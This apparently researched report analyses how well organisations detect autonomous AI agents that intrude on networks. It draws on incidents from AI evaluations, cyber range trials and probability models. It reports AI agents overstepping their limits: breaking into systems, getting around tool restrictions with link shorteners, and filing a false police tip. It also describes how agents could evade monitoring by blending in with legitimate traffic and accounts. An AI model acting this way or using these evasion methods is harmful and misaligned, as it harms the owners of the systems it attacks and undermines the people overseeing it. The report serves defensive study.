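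That exchange makes it likely that people outside AISI became suspicious first. The agent was still running when it reacted to the challenge, and AISI shut down all the runs within an hour of its own alert, so the challenge came before the alert unless it fell within that hour. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment. These people recognised that the contribution was malicious, which was enough to stop it. AISI doesn't say whether they knew an AI agent was behind it.

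No agent got into an outside network, so this was an attempted intrusion. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that several cases came close and that avoiding harm in them depended on people being alert.

AISI's own detection also depended partly on chance. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, so the alert came from its general security monitoring of network traffic, which wasn't designed for AI agents. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. Data leaving by a more ordinary route might not have stood out, and the agents could have continued for longer. Even so, AISI noticed in less than four days, while Anthropic, which had complete records that nobody was reading, took months in at least two of its cases.

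### Misuse that stops short of a break-in

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a further set of cases, most of them much milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. This is an intrusion.
- It got around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. This is a borderline case, since the data was not open to everyone but Claude may not have gained any control over the system.
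- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. This is misuse of a page that anyone can use.
- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own web tool. This broke Anthropic's restrictions rather than an outsider's.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the four break-ins. It withholds the organisations' names and some details at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

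The best-documented case is a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to police during a test on 18 July. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the test required the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, where Claude submitted a made-up eyewitness account of a real killing.

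The tip went into police records, and the email announcing it went to spam, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it until Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. In network intrusion terms, the police had a record and an alert, but nobody had noticed. Reading the email might not have helped much, because the tip would have looked like one from a member of the public, and detectives would have had to investigate it to find out that it was false.

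The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. Anthropic did not know about it for most of that time. The tip came to light 19 days after Anthropic published the results of its search through 481 million records. That search was for incidents as serious as the break-ins, so it may have turned up the tip and excluded it, or missed it altogether.

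### Why none out of seven is not a detection rate

Someone other than the victim was apparently the first to notice each of these seven intrusions. Hugging Face discovered its own intruders, so including that case, victims were first in one out of eight. In Mandiant's investigations of human intruders, victims discovered 52 per cent of the intrusions themselves. The two figures come from very different collections of cases, so they are not good evidence that agents are several times harder to notice than people.

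Mandiant's cases come from organisations that asked it to investigate, so a victim who notices an intruder can enter its statistics by asking for help. A victim who notices an agent is much less likely to appear in a list of agent intrusions, because the victim would first have to work out that the intruder was an agent and then decide to publish. Many organisations that find an intruder just remove it and say nothing.

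AI companies know when one of their models is involved, and several now publish what they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It therefore includes only cases that Anthropic noticed, although a victim may sometimes have noticed first. The company acknowledged in its account of GTG-1002 that "we only have visibility into Claude usage", and no provider's report covers open models that attackers run privately.

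Security firms see different evidence, but it is just as incomplete. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) describe campaigns by autonomous agents that they tracked for Unit 42, and report that the agents left distinct traces. Agents that left no such traces would be less likely to appear in such a study.

In the made-up example below, both columns start with 100 agent intrusions and end with the same published record, which shows how little we can learn from the count.

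| | If victims often notice | If victims rarely notice |
|---|---|---|
| Victim notices first | 40 | 5 |
| Someone else notices first | 14 | 7 |
| Nobody ever notices | 46 | 88 |
| Published cases where the victim was first | 1 (one in 40) | 1 (one in 5) |
| Published cases where someone else was first | 7 (half) | 7 (all) |

In both columns, the public would see eight cases, and in one of the eight the victim was the first to notice the intrusion. Yet victims noticed 40 per cent of the intrusions in the first column and 5 per cent in the second. Telling the two apart would require knowing how often each kind of discovery becomes public, and nobody publishes that.

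Anthropic's search of its test records comes closest to avoiding this problem because, like a staged attack, it did not depend on a victim complaining. Anthropic looked for break-ins among everything the agents had done. By the end of July it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed the break-in.

Two misses out of two is weak statistical evidence, as it was in the CISA exercises, because it is compatible with a detection rate as high as 78 per cent. If the third victim also missed its intruder, that upper limit falls to 63 per cent (0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05). Neither result rules out that most organisations would notice.

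The victims were also probably worse defended than average. Claude got in through weak passwords and other basic faults, and organisations with such faults are likely to have poor monitoring too. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Most of the others may have had better security, but because the model never got into them, it is unknown whether they would have noticed an agent inside.

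## What happens when AI attackers are tested against defenders?

In a trial published in June 2026, AI defenders detected an AI attacker in 13 of the 17 runs that gave a clear result, after a median of 30 minutes. But the defenders had half an hour to prepare, and no published trial seems to have tested an AI agent against a human security team that wasn't expecting one.

### Twenty attacks on two simulated networks

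In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker in all 20 runs of the trial. They told it to imitate one of five hacking groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea. The runs took place in two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attack and defence. One imitated a technology company with about 20 machines. The other was a military exercise that imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 machines behind separate firewalls.

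The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that customers can run on their own machines. Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini, employs most of the researchers. The defender had access to the network's logs and security tools and started 30 minutes before the attacker. The two then worked against each other for about five and a half hours. The researchers measured the time from the attacker's first visible action to the defender's first alert, log entry or response.

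The table gives that time, followed by the number of machines the attacker took over.

| Group imitated | Company network, Opus 4.6 defending | Company network, alias2-mini defending | Military network, Opus 4.6 defending | Military network, alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT28 (Russia) | 30 min; 6 | 8 min; 12 | 90 min; 0 | No time; 0 |
| APT29 (Russia) | 121 min; 3 | 35 min; 6 | 35 min; 0 | 16 min; 0 |
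| APT41 (China) | 21 min; 4 | Never; 11 | 23 min; 0 | Never; 0 |
| APT44 (Russia) | 49 min; 2 | 120 min; 10 | 10 min; 0 | No time; 2 |
| Lazarus (North Korea) | Never; 8 | Never; 10 | 14 min; 0 | No time; 0 |

The table shows four attacks that the defender never detected, although the paper's text gives the number as three. Another three runs have no detection time. In one, the attack crashed the range's console, in another, the defender's session ended before the attacker broke through, and the third was a stalemate. Leaving out these three runs gives a detection rate of 76 per cent, and counting them as misses gives 65 per cent.

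With only 17 runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53 to 90 per cent. That range assumes the runs were independent, which is doubtful because one model made every attack on the same two networks. The choice of defender may also matter. Opus 4.6 detected the attacker in nine of ten runs, while alias2-mini did so in four of the seven runs with a clear result.

The median here can include undetected attacks, unlike Mandiant's median dwell time. Counting each of the four undetected attacks as longer than any detected one raises the median only from 30 minutes to 35.

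These times don't show how soon a person would have noticed, because an alert or a log entry counted as detection and no security staff took part. In a real organisation, the AI defender would still have to stop the attack or convince someone that it was serious, which Hugging Face's triage system was slow to do.

The attackers were also fairly noisy. Network scans and repeated password guesses triggered most of the detections. The agents used none of the usual methods of concealment, even when imitating groups known for stealth, so the results provide little evidence about whether defenders would notice an agent that is good at hiding.

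### Detecting the attacker did not mean stopping it

The attacker won all ten runs on the company network, whether or not the defender detected it. The fastest detection took 8 minutes, and in that run the attacker still took over every machine, including the defender's. On the military network the attacker made almost no progress, even in the run where alias2-mini never detected it.

Balassone and colleagues conclude that detection time is a poor predictor of the outcome. It was a poor predictor of who won, but detection may have limited the damage on the company network. When Opus 4.6 was defending, the attacker took an average of 3.75 machines in the four runs where the defender detected it and 8 in the one run where it didn't. When alias2-mini was defending, the averages were 9.3 and 10.5. There are too few runs to be confident that detection caused the difference.

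Preparation made a clearer difference. The company's security tools came with default passwords, and changing them was the most effective step a defender took. In eight of the ten company runs, the attacker used those passwords to take over the software that managed the network's computers. The attacker's commands then looked like ordinary administration. On the military network, firewalls and separate network segments kept the attacker near the edge.

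Lack of time probably helped the military network's defenders too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), an April study by many of the same researchers, had tested the same two networks. With nobody defending, Opus 4.6 needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take over the military network. In its first session, which lasted just over four hours, it gained control of only three machines. An attack lasting five and a half hours might therefore have achieved little even without a defender. Balassone and colleagues, however, think more time would not have changed their results, because the attackers had run out of ideas and were repeating themselves.

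### The faster defender that lost more machines

The April study included four defended runs on these networks, one for each combination of network and defender. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 after about two hours. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe alias2-mini as ten times faster, but the times they report show it was about six times faster.

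The early detection did little to help alias2-mini, which left the factory-set passwords in place and locked itself out of its own machine four hours into the exercise. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender.

Opus 4.6 changed the passwords of the company's user accounts, and the attacker then needed about 12 hours instead of 4 and took 6 machines instead of 11. But Opus 4.6 had left the monitoring system's password unchanged. The attacker got into that system, found the new passwords in its records and took control of the network.

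On the military network, Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. Alias2-mini was watching the wrong part of the network and did not detect the attack through the monitoring system. The attacker failed anyway, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated logins.

The study's tables show a wider range of results than its headline claim that AI defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent. Besides the four runs above, the tables give 16 results from simpler networks of 6 and 30 machines, where the attacker had an hour to collect digital markers called flags.

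| Defence | Results | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| One defender protecting a single machine, simpler networks | 8 | 60–70% of flags |
| Defenders protecting every machine, simpler networks | 8 | 0% of flags |
| Company network, Opus 4.6 defending | 1 | 46% of machines |
| Company network, alias2-mini defending | 1 | 85% of machines |
| Military network, either model defending | 2 | 0% of machines |

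Nine of the 20 defended results are above 55 per cent. In one of them, the attacker collected 21 of 30 flags, one more than it collected with no defender. The 55 per cent figure appears to come from the company network, where the attacker took 6 machines with Opus 4.6 defending and 11 with no defender.

The eight complete successes on the simpler networks are also weak evidence about detection. On the 30-machine network, the defenders won by making every server unreachable before the attacker could establish itself. They could do this because nobody else was using the servers. A company that did the same would shut out its staff and customers, so it would instead have to detect the attacker among them.

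### Live networks whose staff knew about the test

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents with ten professional security testers on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, which had the ordinary activity that a cyber range lacks. The researchers, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI, tested existing agents and a new one called ARTEMIS, which coordinates several AI agents at once. The better version of ARTEMIS found nine valid weaknesses and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals.

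The university's IT staff knew about the test. One of them watched the network's logs while the agents worked, and staff manually approved flagged actions that the defences would otherwise have stopped. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore did not reproduce real defensive conditions.

They also did not measure detection. Participants scored points for the difficulty and seriousness of the weaknesses they found, and lost none for setting off an alert. The approvals show that some actions attracted attention, but the published results don't include how many there were or whether agents or people took them.

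Even though the staff knew about the test, a count of flagged actions for each participant could have shown whether the defences flagged agents more often than people. The agents and the professionals worked on the same network from the same kind of machine, so their counts would have been directly comparable.

AISI came closer to measuring detection when it tested its own cloud systems. Its paper *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise on a copy of AISI's research platform that had the same monitoring as the real one. Staff gave agents based on several models an ordinary researcher's access and told them to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read.

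A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity as a security event. A more advanced system scanned the cloud environment and ran a small sensor on individual machines. It flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, such as unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to use other credentials.

AISI doesn't report the number of runs or the share of actions that the better system flagged, so we can't calculate a detection rate from this exercise. It is still useful evidence because the agents started with legitimate access, much like a company's own agent that oversteps its task. An organisation with only the basic system would have received no alerts.

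### Why the best-known tests can't answer the question

AISI's cyber ranges are among the best-known tests of whether AI models can carry out a whole attack, but most of them have had no defenders. In one range, The Last Ones, an agent must complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish in April 2026, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in 2 of 10.

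The scoring counts only progress towards the goal. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the grouping of the 32 steps into nine milestones. The range had no active defenders or defensive tools, and an agent wasn't penalised for actions that would trigger an alert, so one that would have set off many alerts could get the same score as one that would have set off none. AISI says it can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

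The same problem applies to Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI was by then building harder tests with active defences.

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, is a partial step in that direction. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

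*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that the range ran automatic endpoint protection but had no security operations centre and no person or AI system to respond to an incident. The results show that the two newer models could get past automatic defences, but not whether a security team would have noticed during the attack, which took GPT-6.2 Astra a median of 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours.

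Zero Energy was easier than a real network in some other ways. A mistake in the router's settings gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. The network also had no real users. But it lacked the neglected old systems that often give attackers a way into real organisations.

Irregular, the contractor that built Anthropic's tests, does score evasion separately. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51. On simulated network attacks they scored 100 and 94 per cent. Zero Energy separated the two models completely, so Astra seems to be much better than Sol at hacking but only slightly better at evasion. But these scores come from short, separate exercises, and 52 per cent does not mean that defenders would miss about half of Astra's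 attacks.

### Would the results hold on a real network?

The 76 per cent detection rate probably overstates how well an ordinary organisation would do against a similar agent. The defender in each run had no other duties and knew an attack was coming. Attacks were also far more frequent than in real life. Each defender in the June trial faced an attack in a six-hour session, roughly 500 times the rate at the research centre in Illinois, which had 11 successful attacks in four years, or about one every 3,200 hours.

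Neither trial with AI defenders measured false alarms, so a defender that treated every scan or failed login as an intrusion would have scored very well. That defender would be useless in an organisation where scans and failed logins happen all day.

The lack of ordinary activity probably mattered less against the noisiest attackers. In the April run on the military network, Opus 4.6 found 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes. That rate equals about 187,000 a day, more than the Illinois centre received on its busiest day. The comparison is rough because the two systems count alerts differently, but an attack like that should stand out on most networks. A quieter agent would be much harder to pick out from the activity of thousands of staff.

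Some conditions worked against the defenders. They had only half an hour to learn a network that a real security team might have known for years, and its security tools still had default passwords. They also made mistakes that an experienced team might have avoided. One Opus 4.6 defender caused five incidents by tightening security too aggressively. A human supervisor might have prevented some of these, but neither trial included one.

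Commercial interests are another reason for caution. Alias Robotics makes alias2-mini. CYBER RANGES employs some of the researchers and supplied both of the larger simulated networks. The June paper nevertheless declares no competing interests.

The individual results look more trustworthy than the headline claims. The researchers published runs in which alias2-mini missed the attacker, locked itself out or lost every machine, even though these make the product look worse. The claims that it was ten times faster and that defenders held attackers to 55 per cent both overstate the results.

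The attacking model is also out of date. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 22 for Mythos Preview, and the newest models now solve a much harder range every time. A stronger attacker might need fewer scans and password guesses to get in, and these were the actions that most often exposed Opus 4.6. But defenders can use newer models too, so the detection rate could have moved in either direction since June.

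## Do agents behave in ways that make them easier or harder to detect?

Most of the AI agents found inside real networks so far have been noisy. They tried thousands of things that failed, repeated steps that had already worked, and left explanations of their reasoning in their scripts. A careful human spy would avoid all of this. But Claude models broke into companies during Anthropic's tests without trying to hide, and at least two of those companies still never noticed them.

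### Three views of what to expect

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to be much harder to detect than earlier attackers. Security tools learn to recognise an attack by seeing the same thing repeatedly. A worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, does the same thing on every machine, so one rule can stop all the copies. Human intruders vary more, but they have habits that defenders can learn. An agent can write new code for each target and change its methods after every failure, so it may never repeat itself often enough for a pattern to emerge. It might also keep its activity below the level that triggers an alert, or blend in with the agents that companies run for their own IT work.

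This forecast dates from May 2026, and the evidence for it is thin. The clearest example of constant change is PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program rather than an agent, which Google's analysts described in 2025. It was designed to have one of Google's own models rewrite its code every hour. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of how attacking agents behave is "almost entirely lacking".

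Researchers at Unit 42 have since collected evidence that points the other way. Dekel and Fakterman tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026 in which a person broke into a web application and then handed the attack to an agent. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reports that the agents arranged their commands under section headings in every campaign and wrote far more comments than they needed. In more than half of the campaigns, the scripts also contained visible notes on what the agents were doing and why.

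These traces are of limited use for detection because an analyst has to read the intruder's scripts to see them. They help to show that an intruder is an agent, but usually only after somebody has noticed the intruder. Sam Rubin, an executive at Unit 42, told reporters in August that organisations are "ill-equipped to detect and to respond quickly" to these attacks, according to CyberScoop.

A third view is that agents change little about what defenders should do. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says of the attack on Hugging Face, "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." The agents exploited software flaws, found credentials and used them to go further, as a person would have done. SANS therefore recommends established defences, such as isolating systems that run untrusted code, limiting what each account can do and watching the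 accounts that programs use. Hugging Face agrees that a capable person could have exploited the same weaknesses. But the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) argues that basic security measures alone can't stop autonomous agents.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues predict what a capable hostile agent could do, while Unit 42 describes what agents did this summer. The main dispute is whether an intruder who keeps changing methods becomes hard to see. Changing the code defeats a rule that looks for that code. But an intruder who wants to spread through a network still has to collect credentials, use them somewhere new and usually connect to a machine outside. Elastic, which sells SIEM and EDR software, advises defenders to watch for these actions rather than for particular tools. It says its existing rules cover several stages of the Hugging Face attack. Elastic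 demonstrated its alert-grouping system on a replay built from public reports and mock data, so the demonstration doesn't establish a detection rate.

### How agents compare with human intruders

The table separates what investigators have seen agents do from what people expect or infer.

| Property | Observed | Conjecture | Effect on detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many actions and failures | Thousands of actions in one attack, most of them failures | Agents generally need more attempts than people | More chances to notice, but more to sort through |
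| Invented credentials and repeated errors | False claims of access; repeats of steps that had worked | Invented credentials cause failed logins that defenders could see | Easier to recognise, harder to reconstruct |
| Ordinary administrative tools | Agents mostly used familiar tools | Agents lack the habits that expose people | About as hard as a skilled person |
| Valid accounts | Stolen credentials carried the Hugging Face attack | Hostile agents will pass for a company's own | Harder, unless the account is used from an odd place |
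| Common public services | Agents sent commands and data through well-known sites | Agents will change sites faster than defenders can list them | Harder for tools that rely on a site's reputation |
| Parallel work from short-lived machines | Many temporary machines worked at once | Evidence will often disappear with the machine | Mixed |
| Patience without fatigue | Days of repeated attempts | Months of quiet waiting | Easier if the agent keeps trying, harder if it waits |

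People do most of these things too. Agents often differ from them in degree, and the evidence about people rarely allows a direct comparison. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* suggests that an agent might try five hundred routes where a person would try five, but these numbers are an illustration, not a count.

### Failed attempts and strange mistakes

Most of the 17,600 actions recovered from the Hugging Face attack achieved nothing. Together they tried enough routes to find one that worked, according to the passage from Hugging Face's timeline that skybrian reproduces. Unit 42 saw the same approach on a smaller scale when one agent tried five ways to gain higher privileges on a machine. IT Brew reports that in an earlier campaign, an attacker used both agents and manual work against more than 460 targets, and Unit 42 could confirm only three break-ins.

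Failures help defenders more when they happen inside a network than on a public server. Public servers face constant probing, so most of those 460 targets had little reason to investigate one more attempt. But Kaspersky points out that legitimate work rarely produces hundreds of failed logins across four systems within ten minutes.

Many organisations treat a blocked attempt as routine information because the defence worked. Hugging Face's defences blocked one kind of request from the agents over several days, and nobody followed it up. The agents then switched to another method, which succeeded. A human attacker might well have done the same, but each failure would have used up time and attention, which an agent doesn't need to ration.

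Agents also make mistakes that people seldom make. Elastic lists several that Hugging Face's responders described:

- repeating a command that had already worked, sometimes seconds later
- following a skilled step with a malformed or pointless one
- taking absurdly inefficient routes to a goal
- mentioning the test that the agent was trying to pass
- leaving encryption keys behind

The repeated commands probably happened because parallel agents didn't share their results, or because an agent lost track of its own results. Elastic recommends using these signs as context for an investigation and advises against blocking activity based on them alone. That seems right, because a tired engineer or a faulty script can also run the same command twice.

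Agents may also be easier to detect when they try credentials they have invented. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude claimed access that it did not have and presented public information as a discovery. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes how people had to check which credentials worked. Trying an invented password should produce a failed login in the victim's records. Irregular doesn't mention any victim who noticed one, so it is an inference that these failures make agents easier to detect.

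An agent's unreliability may help someone notice an intrusion, but the clutter it leaves may also make it much harder to work out how far the intrusion went. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Its staff couldn't distinguish the agent's scattered test code from rootkits, which are programs that conceal an intruder's control of a machine.

### Activity that looks like ordinary work

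The operators of the 2025 campaign relied on familiar, freely available security tools. Irregular argues that their commands would have looked to a victim like those of a busy internal engineer, and that only their sequence would have revealed the attack. An engineer might scan some machines, test an account or summarise a database, but someone who does all three, getting closer to sensitive data each time, looks more like an intruder. Irregular based this on Anthropic's report, not on the victims' logs, so it is a plausible inference about what defenders would have seen.

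Skilled human intruders, including the spies in Mandiant's longest cases, have used legitimate tools to hide for years. An agent that does so gets the same benefit, and Mittelsteadt and colleagues think it might get more, because defenders catch such human intruders partly by learning their routines. However, the agents in Unit 42's campaigns also had routines, such as using section headings every time. Those habits may have done little to expose the agents, because defenders had not yet learned to look for them.

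Valid accounts help an intruder more than ordinary tools do. Once inside Hugging Face, the agents relied mostly on stolen credentials belonging to programs and services. According to noze, their movement depended on identity rather than software flaws. This is consistent with Picus's simulations, where defences blocked only 37 per cent of actions that followed a valid login.

A stolen credential can still look suspicious if it is used from the wrong machine. Some of the credentials the Hugging Face agents used belonged to an internal machine, but the agents used them from a machine outside the company. Kaspersky considers a rule to detect this easy to write and unlikely to produce many false alarms, although the intruder has already made progress by the time the rule triggers an alert.

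Kaspersky also says that the agents used one key to register 181 devices without triggering an alert. noze instead says that 181 is the number of devices already on Hugging Face's private network that the agents could reach with the key. Kaspersky's account reflects worse on the defenders, because a key that suddenly registers 181 devices should be conspicuous, while access to existing devices might look entirely normal until somebody checks who is using the key.

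Agents have also used ordinary public websites to send commands and stolen data. The Hugging Face agents used more than a hundred single-use addresses on one such service, along with sites for sharing text and files. Tools that block sites with bad reputations don't stop this traffic, because these sites have good reputations. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* notes that attackers used public services this way long before AI agents existed. It predicts that agents will replace their addresses faster than people could, so lists of hostile addresses will go out of date sooner.

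Defenders can instead ask whether a particular machine has any reason to contact a site. A machine that converts datasets would not normally need a text-sharing website, even a reputable one. To judge this, defenders need to know what each machine usually does, which is easier for a server with one job than for an employee's laptop.

In a ransomware case described in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker took over the victim's AI services and used them to support the attack. Unit 42 warns that this lets attackers hide an agent's traffic among requests the company expects. The case is an observed example of the blending that Mittelsteadt and colleagues predicted, although a person chose the objectives and made the important decisions. An attacker could not hide this way in a company that runs no AI services.

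### Many machines and no fatigue

The Hugging Face agents worked from many sandboxes, which are isolated environments created for one task and then discarded. Each sandbox started empty, so the agents had to rebuild their tools each time. A defender who traced an attack to a sandbox might find that it no longer existed.

The agents also repeated themselves by rebuilding the same tools, although Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect repetition to be scarce. In the same attack, the agents changed their methods when something blocked them, but parallel workers with little memory of each other's progress did many things twice.

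Agents that work in parallel can behave in ways that one person at a keyboard could not. Unit 42 advises defenders to look for simultaneous logins and for sudden use of AI models by accounts that don't normally use them. Looking for simultaneous logins works best on accounts that belong to people, because ordinary software can also log in from several places at once.

Agents can also use the extra capacity to leave themselves more ways back in. In one campaign that Dekel and Fakterman tracked, an agent placed web shells (hidden programs for controlling a web server) in more than 40 locations, rotating five variants. Finding any one of them would have revealed the intrusion, but removing them all would be harder, and a security team that stopped after the first few could easily believe the intruder had gone.

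Investigators have observed agents showing one kind of patience, which is to keep trying after failures. The Hugging Face agents returned to earlier leads for days, and one campaign that Unit 42 reported lasted 12 days and involved more than 8,000 commands. Recorded Future thinks this persistence was the most important development in the Hugging Face attack, because each failed attempt took so little effort that the next could begin immediately.

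An agent could also avoid detection by doing almost nothing for months, as human spies do. None of the agent intrusions documented so far clearly involved this. The campaign against Mexican agencies lasted at least seven weeks, but a person was giving instructions throughout. An agent that waited quietly would be much harder to find than one that kept trying. There is no obvious technical reason why an agent couldn't wait, but whether it could keep this up for months is still conjecture.

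### What thousands of actions do to the odds

The formula applied earlier to CISA's red teams can also be applied to an agent. Suppose, for illustration, that each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed, whatever happens to the others. For n actions, the formula becomes

P(noticed) = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

For 50 actions this gives about 0.5 per cent. For 17,600 it gives about 83 per cent.

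The 1 in 10,000 figure is deliberately low because many of an agent's actions are as trivial as listing the files in a folder. The earlier calculation gave about 6 in 100, but it used data from Picus, which simulates recognised attack techniques. Only 12,699 of the 17,600 actions came after the agents began entering Hugging Face's internal systems, and counting just those gives 72 per cent.

Under this model, defenders would probably catch the agent but would almost certainly miss a person who reached the same goal in 50 well-chosen steps. This is the best quantitative argument that agents are easier to detect, but it depends heavily on the assumption that each action gives defenders a new chance to notice the intruder.

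Suppose instead that the intruder has no chance of being noticed in 40 per cent of networks, because nobody monitors the machines it uses or nobody reads the alerts. In the other 60 per cent, each action still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed. The final column shows the chance that the intruder is noticed in a network picked at random.

| Number of actions | Every network monitored | 40% of networks blind |
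|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 800 (Unit 42's shortest reported campaign) | 8% | 5% |
| 8,000 (Unit 42's 12-day campaign) | 55% | 33% |
| 12,699 (inside Hugging Face) | 72% | 43% |
| 17,600 (all recovered actions) | 83% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 60% |

The final column can never exceed 60 per cent, however noisy the agent is, because nobody sees what it does on unmonitored machines. This is roughly what happened in the two CISA exercises where the red team went undiscovered. The 40 per cent is invented, but there would be a ceiling whatever the exact figure.

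A wrong decision by an analyst can leave an agent undetected, just as a missing log can. After OpenAI's responders let the test continue on 27 June, similar activity was less likely to worry them because they already had an explanation for it. Once a team has wrongly decided that a kind of alert is harmless, more alerts of that kind may reinforce the mistake.

### When more alerts hide the important one

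Noise can also use up the defenders' time. In the vendor survey described earlier, the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37 per cent of them, or about 1,600. Suppose an agent adds 4,157 weak alerts, which is how many the defender found within 32 minutes in one of the April trials. If the team still investigates 1,600 and picks them at random, the share it reaches falls to

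1,600 ÷ (4,330 + 4,157) ≈ 0.19

The chance that anyone investigates a given alert, such as one about a stolen administrator's credential, has fallen from 37 per cent to 19 per cent. But analysts would look at hundreds of other alerts triggered by the agent, so they would almost certainly see some of its activity. Whether they noticed an intrusion would depend on whether any of those alerts looked serious by itself.

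SANS describes the agents' early scouting at Hugging Face as a series of probes, each too minor for staff to escalate. In Hugging Face's own account, the successful path was hidden among thousands of failures. Kaspersky reasonably concludes that so many failures can both alert defenders and hide the attempts that succeed.

Security teams prioritize alerts rather than pick them at random, and good triage would put the alert about the administrator's credential at the top of the queue if the tool rated it as serious. Software can also group thousands of related alerts into one case. The extra alerts then make the agent easier to detect, because several thousand failures from connected machines are much stranger than any one failure.

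Assuming independence can make the estimate too low as well as too high. Under the model above, 100 failed logins would have only a 1 per cent chance of being noticed. But a working rule that raises an alert after 100 failures in ten minutes would catch them if they all happened within that time. Hugging Face caught the agents in a similar way, by connecting weak signals.

Grouping works only if the evidence reaches the same place. A company that sends its cloud logs to one team and its office computers' alerts to another might mistake one large problem for two small ones. In the SILENTSHIELD exercise, a noisier intruder would have given the administrators, forensic staff and SOC more evidence to examine, but not necessarily enough for any of them to see the full extent of the intrusion.

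### Will agents stay this noisy?

As models become more capable, they should need fewer attempts, which would leave defenders much less activity to notice. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite modelling in which even modest improvements in detection sharply reduce an attacker's success, because each new attempt gives defenders another chance to detect the attacker. This effect depends heavily on the attacker needing many attempts.

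Suppose an intrusion has five stages. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability s, and each failed attempt leads defenders to notice and expel the intruder with probability d. The chance of getting through one stage is

s ÷ (s + d − sd)

and the chance of completing all five is that number to the fifth power. The values below are invented.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Intruder finishes if 1 failure in 1,000 is noticed | Intruder finishes if 1 failure in 500 is noticed |
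|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 62% | 41% |
| 1 in 10 | 96% | 91% |

Doubling the chance of noticing a failed attempt helps defenders a lot against an attacker that fails often, but very little against one that rarely fails. If better models fail less often, defenders who rely on failed attempts will lose much of their advantage, even though their tools work as well as before. They would then need to notice successful steps, such as the use of a stolen credential.

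Some evidence suggests that the mistakes are becoming less common. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point to curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data. In 2025, programs that pay people to report software flaws received a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. By 2026, curl's maintainers were receiving more reports of real flaws than they had before AI, although many of the reports still came from AI. An agent that invents fewer flaws may well invent fewer passwords too. But moving through a live network is different from finding a flaw in published code, because the agent has less information and can't test every idea privately.

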